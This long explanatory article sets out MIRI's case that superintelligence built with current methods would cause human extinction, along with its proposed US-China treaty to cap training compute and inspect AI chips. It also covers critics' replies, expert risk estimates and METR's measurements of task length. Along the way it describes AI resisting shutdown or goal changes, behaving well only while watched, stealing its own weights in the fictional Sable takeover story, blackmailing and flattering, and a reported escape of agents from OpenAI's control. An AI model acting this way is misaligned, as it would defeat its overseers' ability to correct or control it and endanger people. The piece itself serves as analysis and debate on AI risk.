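# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Case That AI Is Nearing Catastrophe, and Its Proposed Treaty to Monitor Computing Power

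## The institute, the proposal and the terms needed to follow them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns for a worldwide stop to developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. MIRI holds that companies may be close to building one, that nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, and that it would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent this. The agreement would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, put large collections of AI chips under inspection and prohibit some AI research, possibly for decades.

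### From building superintelligence to opposing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders pursued this aim because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, according to a strategy update by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky dropped the assumption after looking into it, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

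The institute worked on that problem for about two decades. Between 2006 and 2012 it mostly built a community of people interested in the subject, partly through Yudkowsky's essays, which led to the online forum LessWrong. In 2013 MIRI took its present name and concentrated on the mathematical foundations of alignment, and in 2017 it added a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

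The public reaction to ChatGPT turned MIRI towards politics. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon's update of January 2024 accordingly put policy and communications ahead of research, with an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI as the policy goal. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan seemed even less likely to. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, disagreed in a footnote to the same update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage, and expected more from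 persuading decision-makers at the AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years.

The institute is small for the task it has taken on. MIRI (2024) projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Alignment is now "a fairly small part" of its activities, according to MIRI's *Research* page.

The Technical Governance Team, which grew out of the 2024 change of course, studies how governments could check compliance with an AI treaty, what domestic rules might look like and when developers should stop. It writes technical reports and talks to policymakers, and leaves public campaigning to others. MIRI lists the team's 2026 projects as including work on limiting the data links between chips, so that inspectors can be sure nobody is using them for training, and on whether a banned project could spread its computation over many hidden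 sites. MIRI also says the team gives less attention to institution design, law and economics. The team's draft treaty therefore draws on its own field in the articles on chips and computation, but not in those on councils, disputes and withdrawal.

### The texts

MIRI set out its present case in five texts over about fifteen months. The earliest, *The Problem*, appeared on its website in February 2025 and argues that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) followed in May. It compares four ways governments might respond and judges only one acceptably safe. In that scenario, countries first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects on demand, and later use it to impose a halt.

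Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It makes the extinction argument for general readers, and its companion website carries MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) followed on 18 November and sets out the full agreement, with commentary, precedents and replies to objections. The two drafts are easy to confuse because they share most of their structure and their main numerical limits. However, the book's version creates an agency with a fifteen-seat council, while the November version at first leaves control with the United States and China alone. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* explained the fifteen articles of the November text in plain language.

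### The argument in outline

MIRI argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be lethal, because developers cannot choose its goals and almost any goal it ended up with would give it reason to take the resources people need to live. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction, without an aggressive policy response, at upward of 90%. Superintelligence may also be near. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* treats two or five years as unsurprising and more than twenty as surprising. MIRI adds that nobody can tell in advance how large a training run has to be before it produces something dangerous, so a government that waits for clear signs may act too late. Nor, it argues, can one country solve the problem alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.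 But advanced AI depends on thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor. MIRI therefore proposes that governments agree to halt the advance of general AI capabilities until someone can build superintelligence safely.

Some claims in this argument could be quite wrong without defeating it. The argument doesn't depend on the 90% figure, because Scher and colleagues base their policy case on a 10% chance of extinction, which they describe as a common estimate among experts. They also point out that someone who worries only about war, mass unemployment or terrorism might also want a halt. The six-month estimate could be wrong by a factor of several, and an American pause would still not be sufficient. That estimate covers only the time needed to match the American frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day. Scher and colleagues call it unclear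 how long either country would then need to reach superintelligence. The argument depends much more heavily on the claim about chips. Two governments that distrust each other will not stop unless each can check on the other, and inspectors would have little to count if dangerous AI came to need only a few ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues accept this. They believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that progress in AI or in the way developers build it could undermine the proposal.

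The meaning of "superintelligence" also differs slightly between the texts. In the briefing, it means AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities, such as science, economics and war, which is close to the definition in the November agreement. The book's draft treaty instead defines ASI as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That may suit a legal text, but it makes part of the first claim true by definition, so the briefing's broader wording is fairer for testing the argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence and means AI at human level across all cognitive domains. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that can do AI research by itself, since such a system might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

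### How companies build and run a model

The agreement regulates some stages of an AI system's life and leaves others mostly unregulated.

The model behind a chatbot is stored as a file of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of a calculation influences the next. Producing the weights is expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy, including a thief, can run the model on suitable equipment without repeating the work that produced it.

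Training is the process that sets the weights. A program gives a language model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word, and the program adjusts each weight slightly so that the prediction would have been better. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Much of MIRI's pessimism comes from the fact that engineers can read every weight but cannot say with any certainty why the model made a given choice, and cannot set its goals by hand.

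Post-training is further training of a model that has already learned from a large initial body of data. For example, developers may reward the model for helpful answers or have it practise on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Inference means running the finished model. When someone asks a chatbot what to make with leftover rice, the model calculates a reply and its weights don't change. The agreement would let people keep using existing models but would stop large new training runs. Scher and colleagues insist on stopping before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. If such a model already existed, governments would have to control inference as well, which would take much more invasive measures.

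The agreement measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each one is a single arithmetic step on numbers with decimals, such as multiplying the price of a kilogram of apples by 1.4. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps, which is so large that people write it as a power of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

AI chips are processors designed to do huge numbers of these steps at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor does only a few at once but finishes each one faster. Both drafts measure hardware in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. MIRI rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations a second for the number format most relevant to training.

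Frontier developers need thousands of chips because a single chip would take centuries to train one of their models. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. At 990 trillion FLOP per second, one H100 would need some 320 years for a run of that size. To finish in three months, a company would need about 1,300 H100s working at their full rated speed. Chips in practice fall well short of that speed, and at half speed, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, the number rises to about 2,600. At 2025 prices of around $31,000 each, those chips would cost roughly $80 million, for a model of a size first reached in 2023. The chips must also exchange results constantly, because each correction to the weights depends on the work of all of them, so developers usually pack them close together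 with very fast connections. The result is a large building that uses a lot of electricity and is filled with equipment from few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

### What the agreement would do

Countries that joined would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. They would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onwards, and move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors would check what computations the chips perform (chip-use verification). Because better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation each year, the agreement would also restrict research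 that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research that would defeat the monitoring. It would still allow narrower applications such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. If countries or companies pursued superintelligence anyway, members could respond with export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. The United States and China would form the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would run the monitoring and update the technical limits.

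No government has adopted any such plan, and MIRI does not claim that one is about to. Scher and colleagues state that the political will "does not exist today" and that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They present the text as an example whose thresholds negotiators could change. MIRI is even more modest about the book's version. It describes many of the numbers as best guesses that need further study, says its staff are not well versed in international law, and acknowledges in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the page introducing that version, that they may have made some foolish mistakes.

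MIRI responds to the objection that states will never agree by noting that people often say this about a policy right up to the moment it passes, and that a near-disaster or a surge of public feeling could change matters quickly. This shows only that a halt is possible, because it doesn't account for the policies that never passed. MIRI's staged route is more concrete. The two governments would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the chips and AI research within its own borders. Next they would open secure lines between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would adopt verified limits on training only after testing the inspection methods together.

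## Why MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone

MIRI's argument has five steps: AI will surpass human ability; a system that capable will pursue goals; present training methods do not let developers choose those goals; a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect; and no one could learn from the first such failure. Extinction is as likely as MIRI thinks only if every step holds, and critics have disputed all of them. Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the website Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds the case intriguing but unproven, saying it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen in the world before such an AI exists.

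### AI does not stop at human level

MIRI's main example comes from the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with no information about human games or strategy, and after three days played better than any human. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering, because computers have physical advantages that don't depend on the task. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. An AI that became good at AI research could also improve its own design, and each improvement would help it find the next.

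But Go is a favourable case. It has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from every result. Running a company or fighting a war doesn't give such clear results. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two more reasons AI might stay near human level for a while. Limits on training data make it easier to improve within the human range than to go beyond it. AI skills are also so uneven that a system may beat experts at some contest while still making absurd mistakes, such as forgetting the problem. MIRI agrees that weak AIs will be uneven but expects strong ones to leave the human range entirely.

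Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, takes a position between these two. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving said the largest uncertainty is whether models will stay much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that need judgement and long-term planning. Irving still thinks people make too much of this obstacle.

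If AI stayed near human level for decades, people could still misuse it, and millions of fast copies could still do great damage. But researchers would have time to study systems roughly as capable as themselves, and MIRI's later claims that nobody could resist or correct a misaligned AI would be much weaker.

### Capable systems pursue goals

MIRI says an AI pursues a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Stockfish, the leading chess program, does this on a chessboard. If an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. MIRI argues that long, complicated work in the real world requires the same persistence, because something always goes wrong along the way. It also argues that companies will build persistent systems because customers will pay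 for them.

The danger follows from this persistence. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, anyone standing in the way is an obstacle. So is anyone who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal, because the ball is more likely to reach the top if the AI keeps running with the same goal. The AI only needs to be able to work out what would stop the ball, which doesn't require a survival instinct.

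Many people first respond that a computer cannot want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls putting a version of this objection to Yudkowsky in January 2025. Gowers has since read the book and now thinks well-known rejoinders answer the objection, though he remains too uncertain to defend any particular view of the risk. The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) grants that a cunning AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. MIRI's definition largely avoids this dispute, since a system such as the chess program Stockfish can win whether or not it wants to.

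It is less clear how far an AI's persistence would reach. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains that an agent that always does whatever scores highest on some fixed measure soon has a reason to control everything. Someone who wants everything to be red would compete for materials with someone who wants everything to be a cube, even though red cubes might seem to satisfy both. A model that works doggedly on one assignment and then stops is not obviously an agent of this kind. Stockfish shows what relentless pursuit looks like, but it does not show that training would produce it, because its programmers wrote its aim into the code, which MIRI says nobody can do with a modern AI.

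Without this premise, a vastly capable AI could still be a tool, and the danger would come from whoever used it. That might justify controls, but it would not be a reason to expect everyone to die no matter who builds it.

### Training shapes behaviour without choosing goals

MIRI divides the problem of giving an AI the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system carried it to extremes. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because choosing a good goal doesn't help a developer who cannot install it.

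Developers train an AI on its behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly, but MIRI argues that several different goals could lead to the same answers. It compares this to training a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns to connect certain acts with the whip, but it doesn't come to share the keeper's wish to live, and a hungry enough tiger may attack anyway. MIRI's other main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and one result was a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI might acquire goals that match its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them later, when the AI has far more power and options.

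MIRI also argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be fatal to humans, so not knowing which one it will have is no comfort, just as not knowing the winning lottery number doesn't give a ticket even odds. *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, replies that developers aim for a small set of goals and discard systems that miss it badly, so an AI's goals are not drawn at random. This is a good answer to the lottery comparison, but it does not show that developers can tell a system that has the intended goals from one that only appears to.

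The comparison with evolution has drawn more detailed criticism. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.) They point out that evolution can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think training is more like upbringing than evolution. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too. Kraus adds that no engineer supervised evolution or paused it to run tests and make changes, and that companies have to sell useful products and obey the law.

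MIRI concedes that training is much less random than natural selection, but maintains that both find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them. That reply doesn't really address the finer control that Barnett and colleagues describe. However, finer control over the weights mainly guarantees a closer fit to the behaviour that developers reward, and MIRI worries about situations that training did not cover. Irving gave Reed a small example. Around 2022, DeepMind researchers had a model called Sparrow that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The good behaviour had not carried over to a new kind of task, though in this case the researchers noticed and could change the training.

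If developers could reliably choose an AI's goals, most of the risk of the accidental extinction MIRI predicts would disappear, but people would still have to worry about whose goals the developers chose.

### Whether any evidence could count against the theory

Barnett and colleagues' larger complaint is that no test could disprove MIRI's theory. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because developers repeatedly trained the models until they acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office means to poison everyone. Many motives would fit the act, but nobody should believe that one without specific evidence. The book's online appendix offers some evidence,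 describing six kinds of AI misbehaviour that it presents as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are thoroughly human.

The book came out two months before the essay, but its appendix had already answered the complaint by explaining why friendly behaviour proves little. S.K., a reader who annotated the essay on LessWrong, added in MIRI's favour that no current model could survive without people or take over, so the fact that none has tried is little evidence of what a model that could would do.

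The complaint is fair in one respect. If bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it, then watching today's chatbots can't test it. But other parts of the case do lead to predictions. MIRI expects AI to become more tenacious as it gets better at long tasks, and that prediction would be wrong if systems came to run year-long projects while remaining easy to interrupt and redirect. MIRI's case would also be much weaker if researchers learned to read a model's goals directly and kept finding the intended ones. Optimists have a similar problem, because they expect the good behaviour of present models to survive the step to superintelligence, which nobody has observed either.

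### Wrong goals and superior ability would be lethal

MIRI expects a superintelligence to be indifferent to people rather than to hate them. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes an interview with Ezra Klein in which Yudkowsky compares it to people who build a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap, though they have nothing against ants. MIRI describes three ways in which such a superintelligence could kill people. It could take the land, energy and materials they live on. It could remove them as possible rivals, since people who built one superintelligence might build another with different goals. Or it could build so many machines so fast that their waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

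Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would trade with people instead of killing them. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. It gives the example of horses, which people replaced once they had cars, after which the number of horses depended on how fond people were of them. The example is a good reply to the idea that being useful would protect humanity, but it leaves the argument dependent on the previous premise, because a superintelligence that was even slightly fond of people might keep them.

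A superintelligence willing to kill everyone would also need the ability to do so. MIRI asks readers to imagine it as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and never sleep. Each week they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares liken a fight between humanity and a superintelligence to one between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army.

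Thinking is only part of science, however, and critics including Shahin Kaveh and Kraus object that a superintelligence would face physical and practical limits. Cells take time to grow, factories take time to build, and experiments fail. MIRI accepts part of this, since a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times faster, given the traffic and the time spent in the shop. But it argues that a fast thinker could get by with fewer tests. Google's programmers try several designs a day because testing is cheap, while the designers of space probes plan carefully and simulate what they can. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could work with microbes or tiny machines, which multiply much faster than anything on a human scale and allow much faster experiments.

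This reply shows that ten thousand times as much thinking could produce a very large speed-up, but not how large. Engineers still need years to design space probes, and they still lose some of them. Kraus doubts that self-replicating microscopic factories, which feature in the book's story of an AI takeover, would come easily, especially to an AI only moderately smarter than people. In the story, an AI named Sable steals its own weights and starts a pandemic. Kraus thinks people could strengthen each barrier that Sable gets past. Companies could guard weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap models could read everything a more powerful model writes. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of which might resist. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate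 with each other and leave humans out. This response, too, depends on how badly alignment goes.

A misaligned AI that sought power but was not sure of winning might wait, or it might try and fail. A failed attempt could kill a great many people. It would also give governments the kind of warning MIRI doubts they will get.

### There is no second try

People usually make a technology safe by building it, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. MIRI says this method fails when a mistake could kill everyone. Developers can test and correct an AI before it is strong enough to take over, but once it is, their methods already have to work. The earlier tests may not reveal much, because a superintelligence with bad intentions could behave well until it no longer had to. MIRI compares them to judging whether to give someone great power by watching how that person uses power in a board game, when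 the person knows you are watching.

Kraus asks why there should be a sharp line between "before" and "after", as do Barnett and colleagues. Barnett and colleagues point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but cannot take over the world. AI systems might spend years at a similar level, able to cause trouble but not to take over, while people corrected their faults. OpenAI's models became much more obedient this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that gradual progress might not help. If you tried to enslave dragons, they write, it would hardly matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because in the end they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that people can't learn much from an analogy to animals that don't exist.

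MIRI's argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI capability, because even with gradual progress, some system will be the first whose failure people cannot undo. That system will differ from every earlier one in at least that respect, and the disagreement is over whether lessons from the earlier systems would still apply. Irving thinks they might. The leading companies plan to train models to have good character, use models to supervise other models, and watch them closely for bad behaviour, and Irving told Reed that this combination could work. But all the evidence for it comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and Irving expects a marked change once models surpass their supervisors. Developers can also try again when an experiment to make a model more capable fails, whereas a serious enough failure of alignment may be permanent.

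Kraus thinks the best hope is to use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. The second claim seems too strong. People and computers can check mathematical proofs that they could not have found, so Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to have AI look for theorems about alignment. But it is unclear whether a theorem could cover everything that matters about a real superintelligence.

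People would also have time to react, but Kraus complains that those in the Sable story hardly do. The company that built Sable runs no real safety tests, and when a plague breaks out, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The real world of 2026 was already more alert than the fictional one. Government researchers were testing leading models, and a warning from a departing Anthropic employee drew over 110 million views. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that public alarm may grow but argue that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus thinks would need a book of its own.

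If developers did get second chances, they could find and fix an AI's wrong goals. There could still be a strong case for going slowly and testing thoroughly, but a much weaker one for stopping development everywhere.

### What probabilities experts give

Experts who accept that the danger is real differ widely on how likely it is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That survey is now old for this field, and most recent estimates come from individuals. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate in September 2026 and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The next month, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) compared the odds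 of survival to a coin flip. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several more estimates.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", which some people take to include the collapse of civilisation |
| MIRI's research leadership | Upward of 90% | Extinction, if governments do not respond aggressively |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
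| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% to 20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |

These people are answering different questions. A catastrophe could leave most people alive. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and concerns AI that does not exist yet. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models "low". MIRI's figure assumes that governments fail to act, so someone who expects a treaty could agree with it and still think extinction unlikely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun declines to give a number but calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

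Even when people answer the same question, their estimates are judgements. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but nobody has built a superintelligence, and there is no agreed theory from which to calculate the risk. Hinton has at different times suggested 10% within twenty years, more than 50%, and between 10% and 20%, and told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Jan Leike, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, once gave a range of 10% to 90%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company. Averaging the estimates would not help much, since people who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety and to be asked for a number.

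Small differences over each of MIRI's five steps can also produce large differences in the probability that all five hold. If someone gives each step a 63% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is about 10%. With 87% for each step it is about 50%, and with 98% it is about 90%. Nobody in the table is known to have made an estimate this way, but two people who did could both find every step more likely than not and still end up as far apart as Hubinger and MIRI. Irving says that the 50% estimate is not meant to be precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that Irving doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course.

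## How close AI is to the capabilities MIRI fears

MIRI does not name a test score or a date at which AI becomes dangerous. The numerical thresholds in its draft agreement apply to the computation that goes into a model, not to what the model can do. Scher and colleagues set them low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They accept losing some useful AI because thresholds set too high might allow a catastrophe. MIRI warns that AI is close to a dangerous point, which people may recognise only after they have passed it.

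This makes the warning hard to test. Nobody can measure how close AI is to a danger threshold without knowing where the threshold is, and a sceptic could fairly ask why the same reasoning would not have justified stopping AI development in 2015. The answer has to come from what AI can do now, and MIRI singles out two abilities that would change the situation.

One capability MIRI fears is AI that can do AI research without people, so that each generation of AI could build the next. In 2025 Scher and colleagues called it "unclear" how far off this was and cited independent experts whose median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2033.

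How fast AI would improve after that matters a good deal. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *The Problem*, a critic objected that MIRI's argument relies on AI advancing very quickly past human level. The critic estimated that if people had three years to work with near-human AIs first, an AI takeover would be about a third as likely. A defender conceded that the passage on how soon AI surpasses people at any task it can do at all was "decidedly hyperbolic", but doubted that three years would change the conclusion.

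The other ability is to cause a catastrophe merely by running. Once a model had it, a ban on new training would come too late. The model would not have to be superintelligent; one that could guide an amateur through making a plague might be enough.

### MIRI's account of the past year

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews what had happened by September 2026, the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It begins with the rise of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Ordinary programmers found that agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code could do software tasks that took people hours. By March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at what the three call a nation-state level, and in April the company announced Project Glasswing to head off a cybersecurity crisis. They also describe agents that escaped from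 OpenAI's control over the summer.

Earlier in the year, MIRI had published an op-ed in the Washington newspaper *The Hill* urging the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt to frontier AI development. Soares has become more specific about timing. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares told a podcast host the chance that "we don't have a decade" looked higher than 50%. Soares compared this confidence to that of someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, who can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate.

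Repeated measurements of the same ability are more useful for judging how much further AI has to go than the anniversary post's list of striking events. An agent that saves a programmer an afternoon still can't do an AI researcher's job, and MIRI would probably have drawn up a worrying list in most recent years.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

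The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually did at least as well as the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

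This was fast even to people who follow the subject closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Less than two months later, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, thought the prediction much too conservative. The November result was a little above the 24-hour median Cotra had predicted in January.

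The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. Of the 228 tasks METR (2026) used from January, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and some of the human times for long tasks were guesses. METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Having two specialists do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would mean paying for 3,200 hours of work.

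*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

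A more serious limit is that most of these tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers can train models on similar problems, so progress on these tasks may be unusually fast. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a test that gives models no outside tools, though it had too little earlier data to be sure.

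Mathematics shows how far AI can get when it can check its work. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right, a year earlier few people would have expected AI to complete such a proof. But in mathematics only one of thousands of agents needs to succeed, because a proof checker will pick out the correct proof. AI has no similar way to pick out the best of 10,000 business plans.

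METR therefore also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes one in which models designed new tests of AI. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated some newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

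Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. By Naam's numbers, the companies' best models could reliably do real research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Critics answered that the conversion from benchmark scores to task lengths may be poor, that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. These points could shrink the gap, but to close it they would have to account for a factor of more than 30.

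### What another year of doubling would mean

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. At that pace, 27 hours would become about 270 by November 2027, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A year later it would be about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference to the forecast. The increase from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is nearly five doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between. That slower rate would give about 195 hours after a year instead of 270. The average rate from 2019 to 2025, which Cotra puts at a little less than two doublings a year, would give under 108 hours.

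The calculation also assumes that each doubling is an equal step, which may not be true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time humans needed. Nobody knows whether this continues at 270 hours, where there are few tasks to test.

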